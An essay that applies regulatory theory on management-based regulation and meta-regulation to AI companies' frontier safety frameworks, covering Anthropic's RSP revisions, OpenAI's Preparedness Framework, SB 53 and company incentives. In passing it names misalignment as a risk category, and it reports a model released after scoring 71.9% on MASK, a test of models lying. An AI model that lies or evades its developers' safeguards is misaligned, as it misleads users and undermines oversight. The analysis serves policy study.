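# Management-Based Regulation, Meta-Regulation and AI Safety Frameworks

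## What are management-based regulation and meta-regulation?

An AI safety framework is a company's written policy for finding and controlling severe risks from its most capable models. Governments have long required firms in other industries, from meat plants to chemical works, to write similar plans, so two bodies of regulatory theory about such plans are relevant to AI safety frameworks. Management-based regulation is a type of rule that requires firms to analyse the risks they create, write plans to control them and, in most versions, follow those plans. Meta-regulation is oversight, by the state or by other outsiders, of how firms regulate themselves. Both differ from plain self-regulation, in which a firm or an industry sets its own rules without any legal duty to do so.

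### Three points at which a rule can act

Management-based regulation got its name from Coglianese and Lazer. Their 2003 paper, *Management-Based Regulation*, divides the work of any organisation into planning, acting and output. Output includes the goods a firm sells and its side effects on others, such as polluted air or injured workers. All regulation ultimately aims to change those side effects, but a rule can apply to any of the three stages.

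Technology-based regulation intervenes at the acting stage by prescribing the equipment or steps a firm must use, such as a particular filter on a chimney. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage. It prescribes a measurable result, such as a ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Pollution taxes and tradeable permits mostly belong in this category too, since the regulator still has to measure what each firm emits. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. The regulator lists what a plan must contain (typically the hazards, the measures against them, procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, and staff training), and the firm fills in the substance.

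Laws that make firms publish information are harder to classify, and Coglianese and Lazer sort them by purpose. If a law is meant to inform the public, disclosure is the goal, and the regulator can pursue it with any type of rule. If it is meant to make managers notice and worry about the harm their firm does, they count it as an elementary form of management-based regulation, because all planning requires gathering information.

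### When each type fits

The choice between types of regulation depends partly on cost. If research, monitoring and enforcement were free, any type would work. A government could write an infinitely detailed technology rule and revise it after every invention, or set exactly the right tax on every harm. In practice, governments have to pay for this work, and Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can usually find out more cheaply than the government how its operations cause harm and how to reduce it. But the firm has little reason to pay for that research, and even less to share the results. The regulator therefore needs to get firms to find this information and use it for the public's benefit, and the best way to do that depends on two questions.

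One question is whether the government can measure the harm, or something that tracks it closely, at reasonable cost. The measurement can be indirect, as when a regulator calculates a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. The other question is whether the firms are alike, meaning that most of them have similar operations at a given moment and that their technology stays stable over time. Three companies with near-identical equipment would still be poorly suited to a rule requiring a particular technology if they all replaced that equipment every year.

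| | Firms similar and technology stable | Firms differ or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Performance-based or technology-based rules | Performance-based rules |
| **Results costly to measure** | Technology-based rules | Management-based rules |

The case for requiring plans in the bottom right-hand cell rests partly on showing that the alternatives work badly there, which doesn't show that plans work well. Coglianese and Lazer also give positive reasons: decisions fall to the people who know most about the risks, managers may find their own rules more reasonable than the government's, and firms can experiment. They describe these as potential benefits, which depend on whether the regulator can get firms to plan with the public goal in mind and then act on the plan. They also don't treat the table as a strict rule. Requiring good management may sometimes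 work better than requiring the available technology, even in a uniform industry, and a regulator can ask the two questions about each part of a problem separately and combine the answers.

### HACCP and two other American programmes

Food safety shows how an industry ends up in that cell. For most of the twentieth century, inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff" that misses microbes. Laboratory tests find microbes, but they cover only a few samples, and perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. Plants also differ greatly, even when they make the same kind of product. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote rules for fruit juice, it observed that no two processors had the same ingredients, technique and premises. From the mid-1990s, both agencies therefore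 turned to Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a system in which each plant writes and follows its own hazard plan.

A plant that sells cooked chicken, for example, begins with a flow chart of every stage the food goes through after it arrives. For each stage, it identifies the hazards, such as *Salmonella* surviving in the meat, and assesses how likely they are. Next, the plant picks its critical control points, the places in the process where it can eliminate a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For *Salmonella*, the obvious choice is the oven. The plant then sets a critical limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature at the centre of the meat. Its plan also lists how staff will check that limit, and how often.

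The plan must also specify what happens when a check fails. The plant must find and remove the cause, bring the oven back under control, take steps to prevent a repeat, and keep the affected chicken off the market. The plant also needs a way to judge whether the whole plan is working, and it must keep extensive records for its own evaluation and for inspectors.

The government chooses none of the limits or equipment in the plan. The agencies publish more detailed guides, but these are not binding. A fish processor may depart from the FDA's guide if it can show scientifically that its own measures are adequate. The USDA did add performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* alongside the plans, a combination that the two-question test allows. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* standard exceeded the department's powers because it partly measured contamination already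 on the raw meat when it arrived.

The chemical accident rules follow the same pattern in more detail. They followed the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people. A 1992 rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and a 1996 rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public outside the plant. Under the OSHA rule, a firm must analyse what could go wrong in each process that uses listed chemicals, rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and past incidents, and write operating procedures for normal running and emergencies. It must certify those procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years. The EPA rule specifies what written instructions must cover, from initial startup to emergency shutdown and equipment inspections.

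The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) is much looser. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace how those chemicals move through their facilities and plan how to use less. State regulations require little more than "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify options. Firms do not have to carry out their plans.

The table compares the programmes as Coglianese and Lazer described them in 2003. A dash marks a point that their article does not address.

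| Programme | Plan | Duty to follow it | Prior approval | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACCP | Yes | Yes | No; inspectors review plans afterwards | —; inspectors have access to plans and records |
| Chemical accident rules (OSHA and EPA) | Yes | Yes | —; EPA and state inspectors can check without notice | —; workers must have access to OSHA operating procedures |
| TURA | Yes | No | A state-authorised planner certifies each plan | No; plans are confidential |

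Only the first column is the same in every row. Approval can differ even within one industry. Canadian regulators approved fish processors' HACCP plans before use, while the FDA, which had fewer resources for the task, reviewed them only afterwards. A law can therefore require a plan without settling whether the firm must follow it or whether anyone outside the firm and the agency will read it.

### Parker's open corporation

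The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker makes who gets to read and challenge the plan central to her work. Her book *The Open Corporation* starts inside the firm. Its second chapter, *The potential for self-regulation*, describes three phases that management has to pass through: committing to respond to a social or legal responsibility, acquiring specialised skills and knowledge, and building that purpose into the company's institutions (Parker, 2002). Outside influence can change the company's course at each phase, and it has to continue into the next phase or the response may go wrong there.

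According to Spender's (2002) *Book Review* of the work, Parker thinks it is too simple to picture a company as an amoral calculator that will do any of this only if the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking the law. Parker argues that companies also want to look legitimate and respond to shame and bad publicity, and that some influential people inside them want to behave responsibly for its own sake. Parker's theory depends on those people, such as environmental managers, in-house lawyers and compliance staff, because they carry outside values into the firm's decisions.

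Good intentions among staff come to little without a structure behind them. Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, list what Parker, from her fieldwork and a review of the literature, considers the minimum for an effective internal system:

- Someone must be clearly responsible for compliance. That means a specialised officer with real influence, regular oversight by the board, and a route for bad news to reach the top without passing through line managers.
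- The company must regularly evaluate its compliance processes and their results, and verify the reports that its own staff produce.
- Internal discipline must back the system, with swift consequences for misconduct and credit for good work, in a way that lets the company learn from individual mistakes.
- Outsiders must be able to contest what the company does. At the least this takes a complaints system that can spot patterns and report them to someone able to fix the cause.

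A conventional compliance manual would contain most of this, but Parker goes further in the last item. In *The three strategies of 'permeability' in the open Corporation*, Parker (2002) wants management to be permeable to democracy, without asking companies to become democracies. Management should draw on employees' own values, report to and consult the people its decisions affect, enable them to challenge it, and have routines for learning from what they raise.

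Parker gives two reasons for this openness, most plainly in a later chapter, *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker 2021). She argues first that regulators cannot do the job alone. An agency that enforces fair pay may lack the staff to audit every restaurant in a celebrity chef's chain, but employees and unions can expose underpayment and press banks, investors and customers to withdraw their support until the chef puts proper systems in place. Her second reason concerns legitimacy. Firm and regulator partly negotiate what counts as compliance in a given case, and unless public interest groups take part, nobody holds either side to account for what they agree.

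*Meta-regulation*, the ninth chapter of Parker (2002), argues that law should add a "triple loop" by forcing companies to evaluate their own self-regulation and report on it. Agencies could then determine whether workplaces are safer or the environment cleaner, which requires evidence of results as well as a company's account of its procedures. The triple loop rests on the enforcement pyramid from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which an agency begins with advice and persuasion and, if those fail, escalates through warnings and penalties to prosecution and finally the loss of the firm's licence.

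Some of Parker's proposals are contentious. She would require companies above a certain size to have "access to justice plans" for the people their power affects. Judges who found a plan inadequate would send it back for the company to fix rather than impose a solution. She would also protect a company's self-evaluations from disclosure in litigation. Spender calls both ideas "a little dangerous", since they keep courts away from questions of substantive rights and create stores of information that no judge can examine. The objection is strong on Parker's own premises, because outsiders cannot contest information they cannot see. But she was trying to solve a real problem, which Coglianese and Lazer also note in environmental management, where a firm's candid internal audit could become evidence against it.

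Parker has become less confident in the theory. In a 2021 chapter, she concedes that it presupposed strong governments, a strong civil society and a credible threat of delicensing, which are often missing in practice. In *Reconstituting the Contemporary Corporation through Ecologically Responsive Regulation*, Parker and Haines (2023) add that pressure from business tends to keep wider duties either voluntary and vague or binding but narrow.

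### How the two ideas differ

Coglianese and Lazer treat the public goal as given and ask which instrument achieves it at least cost. They describe the government as a kind of "meta-manager" with a principal-agent problem, because it has to steer firms that know more than it does and want something else. Parker asks how a company can be made answerable in a democracy, to its workers and neighbours as well as to an agency. The two approaches can lead to very different judgments of TURA. A confidential plan that a firm need not follow may be a sensible instrument if firms tend to find savings once they look for them. It is deficient by Parker's standard, however much toxic waste it prevents, because the people who live near the plant cannot read it or challenge it.

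Management-based regulation and meta-regulation overlap, since a legal duty to plan is one way for a state to oversee self-regulation, and writers have not consistently distinguished the two terms. Coglianese and Lazer list an older term, "enforced self-regulation", from Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), among the forerunners of management-based regulation. Parker objects that later writers have reduced meta-regulation to an arrangement between one regulator and one firm, in which the firm submits its risk plan for approval and the public has no part.

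## Do AI companies' safety frameworks fit the model?

AI companies wrote their first safety plans before any government required them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first plan that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published plans, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

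Three of these frameworks come from the best-known developers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in a post that it extended in April 2026 to cover version 3.1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, but the company still used it in September to classify a new model, Astra.

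### From hazards to safeguards

A framework starts with hazards, as a HACCP plan does. The company chooses a few kinds of severe risk and works out threat models, which are plausible ways a model's abilities could lead to a catastrophe. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists three such risks for OpenAI: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

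The company then sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by giving someone with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it could create an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. It made its first Critical designation in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

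Anthropic has a more elaborate threshold for automated AI research. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation and is likely to accelerate further. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

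The company uses evaluations to check whether a model has reached a threshold, and the result determines which safeguards apply. The table matches these parts to the steps of a HACCP plan.

| HACCP step | Counterpart in a safety framework | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Risk categories, capability thresholds and evaluations | OpenAI tests models for biological, chemical and cyber abilities |
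| Critical control points | Safeguards on the use and theft of models | Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers |
| Critical limits | The standard a safeguard must meet | Anthropic's classifiers must be at least as robust as its first generation |
| Monitoring | Continual checks on the safeguards | Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around them |
| Corrective action | Conditions for halting release or development | OpenAI holds back a High model until its safeguards are adequate |
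| Evaluation of the whole plan | Internal and outside review, then revision | A third party checks Anthropic's compliance with its procedures about once a year |
| Records | Published reports | Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months |

Capability thresholds differ from critical limits, although a company sets both in advance. When chicken leaves the oven below its critical limit, the control has failed and the plant must hold back the meat. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company learns that a hazard is present and that it now needs a control equivalent to the oven, but nothing has failed yet.

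The standard for the safeguard is the closer equivalent of a critical limit, but frameworks often define it imprecisely. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for future levels of ability. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. An inspector would have to judge that argument rather than compare a measurement with a number, as with a temperature limit.

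It can be hard to tell even whether a model has crossed a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with access to non-public data agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. In a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

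The governance part of a framework covers much of what Parker considers the minimum for an internal compliance system. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and can report to an executive who does not answer to that officer. At least 200 employees see each risk report in full. It is less clear that the policy meets Parker's requirement that outsiders can contest decisions. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a risk report covers models past the automated research threshold and redactions keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board, can also request a review. The policy gives the wider public no formal way to challenge a decision.

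### Three kinds of pressure on the company

A framework that a company adopts by choice is self-regulation, however detailed it is. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and its board can approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the policy, though its best-known safety document, is not a reliable guide to what the company must do by law.

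A safety framework becomes management-based regulation when the law requires a company to write and follow one, and outside oversight of the company's system is meta-regulation. Besides inviting in METR's reviewers, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, as its chief executive explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026).

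Oversight is limited when it depends on a company's invitation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to state their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, but the public has to rely on the evaluators' account of what the evidence showed. Amodei proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, which would give this kind of oversight a basis in law.

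### What the laws require

SB 53, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer defines thresholds for potentially catastrophic abilities and assesses whether a model has them. The legislature did not set any thresholds itself. Developers can use a framework without the state's approval, and the law does not require an independent audit.

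SB 53 is named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but only its duty to publish concerns transparency. The word "write" creates a planning mandate, a legal duty to analyse risks and draw up a plan. "Implement" and "comply with" create an implementation mandate, a legal duty to carry the plan out. A company could satisfy a pure disclosure law by posting a page admitting that it had no thresholds, whereas a developer that publishes a threshold and then ignores it violates SB 53 and risks a civil penalty. TURA took nearly the opposite approach, with plans that were confidential and optional.

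New York and Illinois have also passed laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of all three states as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three therefore make the company's own plan central. New York's law, the RAISE Act, also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which adds an element of meta-regulation.

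Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. But the EU's AI Act separately obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the Code is one way to show that they have done so. Signatories must write a framework, implement it and give it to the EU's AI Office. They don't need approval first, and they publish a summary only where this helps to control the risks. The Code also calls for independent evaluators to test models, with some exceptions.

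The Code is stricter than SB 53 about how a company sets its thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a measure that requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This stops a company from setting only thresholds that its model has already passed, but the company still decides how far away the next one should be.

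### Why plans rather than fixed rules?

Under the two-by-two test, plans suit problems where results are hard to measure and firms either differ from one another or keep changing. Catastrophic risk from AI clearly meets the measurement condition. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions every year and tighten the limit if they are too high, but it can't regulate catastrophes this way, because they are rare and it wants to prevent them altogether. It could measure a model's dangerous abilities instead, but the harm also depends on safeguards and on who is trying to get around them. Tests of those abilities also go out of date quickly. In 2024 Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations from its policy, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often.

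The condition about firms is less clear-cut. There are only a few leading developers, and they build similar systems by similar methods. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared use capability thresholds, and the most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If the technology weren't changing, a regulator could probably learn enough about these companies to write one set of technical rules for all of them. The case for plans therefore rests mainly on how fast the technology changes.

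In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) emphasise how varied AI is as much as how it changes. They argue that a rule has to generalise, so it works best for a stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI is a poor match, since a program that looks for skin cancer has little in common with one that recommends films, and each can fail because of its data, its training or the setting in which people use it.

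The harms also vary. Coglianese and Crum discuss a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, social media feeds that showed a girl material about self-harm before her suicide, and a hiring program that favoured men. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a regulator bans race as an input, a model may still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race.

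Coglianese and Crum therefore want regulators to put AI on a "leash" instead of building "guardrails", which would require knowing AI's path in advance. Firms would have to document what a system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, and monitor it after release. Regulators could demand access to those records and have outsiders audit them. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan in the Arizona case might have asked for more testing at night.

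"Leashes, Not Guardrails" favors management-based regulation, but it accepts a prescriptive rule alongside a company's plan where a risk is well specified and the right response is obvious. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions for self-harm, or require an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes.

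Much of the variety in this argument disappears with AI companies' safety frameworks, which cover a handful of developers and a short list of catastrophic risks, not film recommendations or hiring software. Some variety remains because people can use one general-purpose model for countless tasks, which Coglianese and Crum note makes uniform performance tests difficult. But a developer checking whether its model could help someone build biological weapons doesn't need to understand every other use. The arguments from change and from the developer's better information apply to these frameworks more easily than the argument from variety.

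A narrower set of risks also leaves more room for the prescriptive rules that Coglianese and Crum allow. The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a fairly well-specified problem. For two of its thresholds, Anthropic expects developers will probably need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Lawmakers could require such a security level directly and leave less settled questions, such as how to test for misalignment, to the companies' plans.

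The leash model also fits catastrophic risk less well, because it relies partly on correcting harms after they occur. For social media, Coglianese and Crum suggest channels through which users report harms after release, so that the firm can respond. This is a sensible way to find out that a feed is harming teenagers, but it would be too late for a model that had helped someone start a pandemic. The important checks for such risks have to come before release, and in some cases before training continues.

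Coglianese and Crum provide for stricter oversight where the danger is greater, including requiring a regulator to approve the management plan. Approval is more practical for AI because there are few leading developers. The FDA lacked the resources to approve every fish processor's plan in advance, but an AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen plans to read. The main difficulty would be hiring people who could judge them. The case for letting AI companies write their own plans is therefore a weak argument for leaving those plans unreviewed.

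### Have the plans kept up?

The frameworks' revision histories provide a test of the claim that plans adapt faster than laws. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but none for automated AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and turned the self-copying threshold into a checkpoint for further evaluation, because it no longer thought those abilities alone called for stronger safeguards. If lawmakers had copied the 2023 policy into a statute, they would have had to amend it within about a year. The AI research threshold was in place before California passed SB 53, and by November 2026 Anthropic had declared it met.

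Companies have added safeguards in the same way. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). That month, Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" to its framework in certain domains. SB 53 was already in force, but it requires developers to describe how they set thresholds and does not list the thresholds itself, so a company could add one without waiting for the legislature.

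OpenAI's changes in 2026 show both the speed and a weakness of this process. By August, according to Constantin, the company was rewriting its framework and had new monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for documenting safety during training, and the company was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Few legislatures could have moved so quickly. But the rewrite followed a security breach and came as Astra was approaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the company was partly catching up with its own technology.

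Companies can remove risks from a plan just as easily. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it took out persuasion, the risk that models could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company planned to address this risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind published a framework that included harmful manipulation. Either decision may be reasonable, since persuasion is hard to measure and OpenAI did not abandon the problem. But a law that only requires each company to follow its own plan has to accept both. Lawmakers who want every framework to cover manipulation must list it in the statute and keep that list of risks up to date themselves.

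## Will a company write a demanding plan and keep to it?

If a law leaves the content of a plan to the company, the law's effect depends on what the company gains or loses by planning carefully and following through. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. The company first decides whether to plan. Once it has planned and knows what its options would cost, it decides whether to carry them out.

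### Two decisions and four scenarios

The model has five quantities:

- Cp is the cost of planning, which the firm knows from the start.
- M is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan. It is negative if the plan costs the firm more than it brings in. The firm learns M only by planning.
- E(M) is the payoff the firm expects before it has planned.
- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
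- P2 is the expected penalty for planning and then not following the plan.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so a regulator can raise it through larger fines or better detection.

A firm that has a plan will carry it out if M, its net gain from doing so, is greater than −P2, meaning that any loss is smaller than the expected penalty for ignoring the plan. It will write a plan in the first place if E(M) − Cp, the expected gain minus the cost of planning, is greater than −P1, meaning that any expected loss is smaller than the expected penalty for not planning. Without penalties, both cut-offs are zero, which gives four scenarios, depending on whether M and E(M) − Cp are each above or below zero.

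| Scenario | E(M) − Cp | M | Mandate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | Positive | None |
| B | Negative | Positive | Planning |
| C | Positive | Negative | Implementation |
| D | Negative | Negative | Planning and implementation |

In scenario A, firms regulate themselves because it pays. Coglianese and Lazer place voluntary environmental management schemes here, though they warn that some firms may join only for the publicity. In scenario B, firms won't look for savings unprompted but will take the ones they find. TURA, the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, is based on this assumption. In scenario C, a firm looks for savings and instead finds a measure that would help the public at the firm's expense.

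Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common, and give food safety as their example. Contaminated food is hard to trace to a particular plant, so the plant doesn't bear the full consequences of poor hygiene. HACCP therefore requires plants both to write a plan and to follow it. Catastrophic risk from AI mostly fits scenario D too, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

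### How enforcement can discourage planning

An implementation mandate also changes the first decision, because a firm that expects to have to follow its plan will consider what planning might uncover. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million and otherwise expects to find nothing worth doing. E(M) is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that.

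Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. E(M) becomes $100,000 − $200,000, or minus $100,000. The firm would refuse to plan even if planning were free, and the public would lose any benefit from the savings the firm might have found.

A penalty for not planning can correct this only if it exceeds $100,000 plus the cost of planning. Even then, the firm can plan but leave the $2 million measure out of the documents, which returns its expected payoff to $100,000. Coglianese and Lazer therefore argue that an implementation mandate needs at least some planning requirements to make the firm's analysis visible to the regulator. They also point out that the firm can most easily hide hazards that only an expert insider could spot.

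### What SB 53 rewards

SB 53 contains both mandates, as scenario D requires. But it lets developers largely decide what to promise and then enforces those promises, so a precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids. The easiest way for a developer to comply is to promise only what it would have done anyway, which makes P2 irrelevant.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes two disputes that show why wording matters. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. In one dispute, xAI promised in 2025 not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anyone could compare that score with the limit, but xAI argued that the limit did not cover coding models.

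A dispute over OpenAI's framework was harder to judge. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Critics argued that this rating obliged the company to add safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that the company had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability the company had no robust way to evaluate. No independent body could settle the question before release.

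Companies have also separated their legal promises from their more ambitious ones. Gallagher criticises Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for defining tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI likewise covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act in a *Frontier Governance Framework* that is separate from its Preparedness Framework. This means that the state enforces the less demanding text, though companies can have innocent reasons for the separation. A compliance document has to follow the law's definitions, and keeping it separate spares the voluntary policy from cautious legal editing.

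The penalty is small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the maximum as $1 million per violation and adds that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Suppose a framework requires a company to hold back a finished model for a month while it improves a safeguard, and the delay would cost $100 million in lost sales, so M is minus $100 million. If the state were certain to detect the breach and impose the maximum fine for one violation, P2 would be $1 million, and the company would be $99 million better off breaking its promise. The state would have to prove 100 violations to remove that advantage.

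The invented figure is plausible. In *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) put OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $6.7 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes.

Pressures besides fines also deter companies from breaking public promises. A company that breaks one may lose customers, staff and political goodwill, and consumer protection agencies can treat the breach as deception. Like SB 53, these pressures work less well when a promise is vague, because it is harder to show that the company broke it.

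Under liability law, a victim can sue over an injury whatever the company promised. But Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes too weak, especially for problems such as pollution. A catastrophe could also cause far more damage than any company could pay for, and a lawsuit would come too late to prevent it. Other regulators, such as the EU's AI Office, add some pressure. The US government also runs a review process for new models, although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely undisclosed.

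### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had made the most prominent promise of this demanding kind. The company promised that if a model reached a certain level of ability, it would put matching safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed the commitment to pause.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains what replaced it. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguards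 if it could do so at similar cost. It also began publishing a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. The federal government had not acted on AI safety as the company had hoped. Some future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone, since RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights currently unachievable. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing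 ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, described a further problem. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". This closely matches the Coglianese and Lazer model, because declaring that an AI system had crossed a threshold could trigger a ruinous slowdown, much as finding the $2 million measure would hurt the firm in their example. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. An honest company would still want to remove the pressure, because outsiders have to rely on the company's own tests.

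People disagree about how binding the old promise was. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund found such an escape clause in a footnote. They also think Anthropic failed to correct a widespread impression that the promise was firm, and has lost trust as a result.

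Critics objected to both the change itself and how Anthropic had presented the old policy. Williams and Freund argue that the promise had made it more damaging to Anthropic's reputation to release a model without adequate safeguards. They argue that there will be less outcry if the company acknowledges high risk in a report and defends the release. They also worry that other companies will weaken their frameworks without offering more transparency in return. And if only collective action can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Gallagher thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

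Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the promise in its policy, it would either have honoured it and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the extra risk its models posed. They preferred that the company drop the promise openly. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also implies that a promise that put one company at a disadvantage was unlikely to survive.

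The original model covers one firm at a time, and this case shows how rivals affect M. A company loses much more by pausing if its competitors keep going. A law that made every developer stop at the same threshold would reduce that loss. SB 53 doesn't do this, because it holds each developer to its own framework. A duty to follow a plan also does little good if the company can remove a demanding promise before it takes effect.

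### OpenAI pauses anyway

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, around the time of Anthropic's revision, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without action from regulators. But OpenAI did slow down in August, when it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

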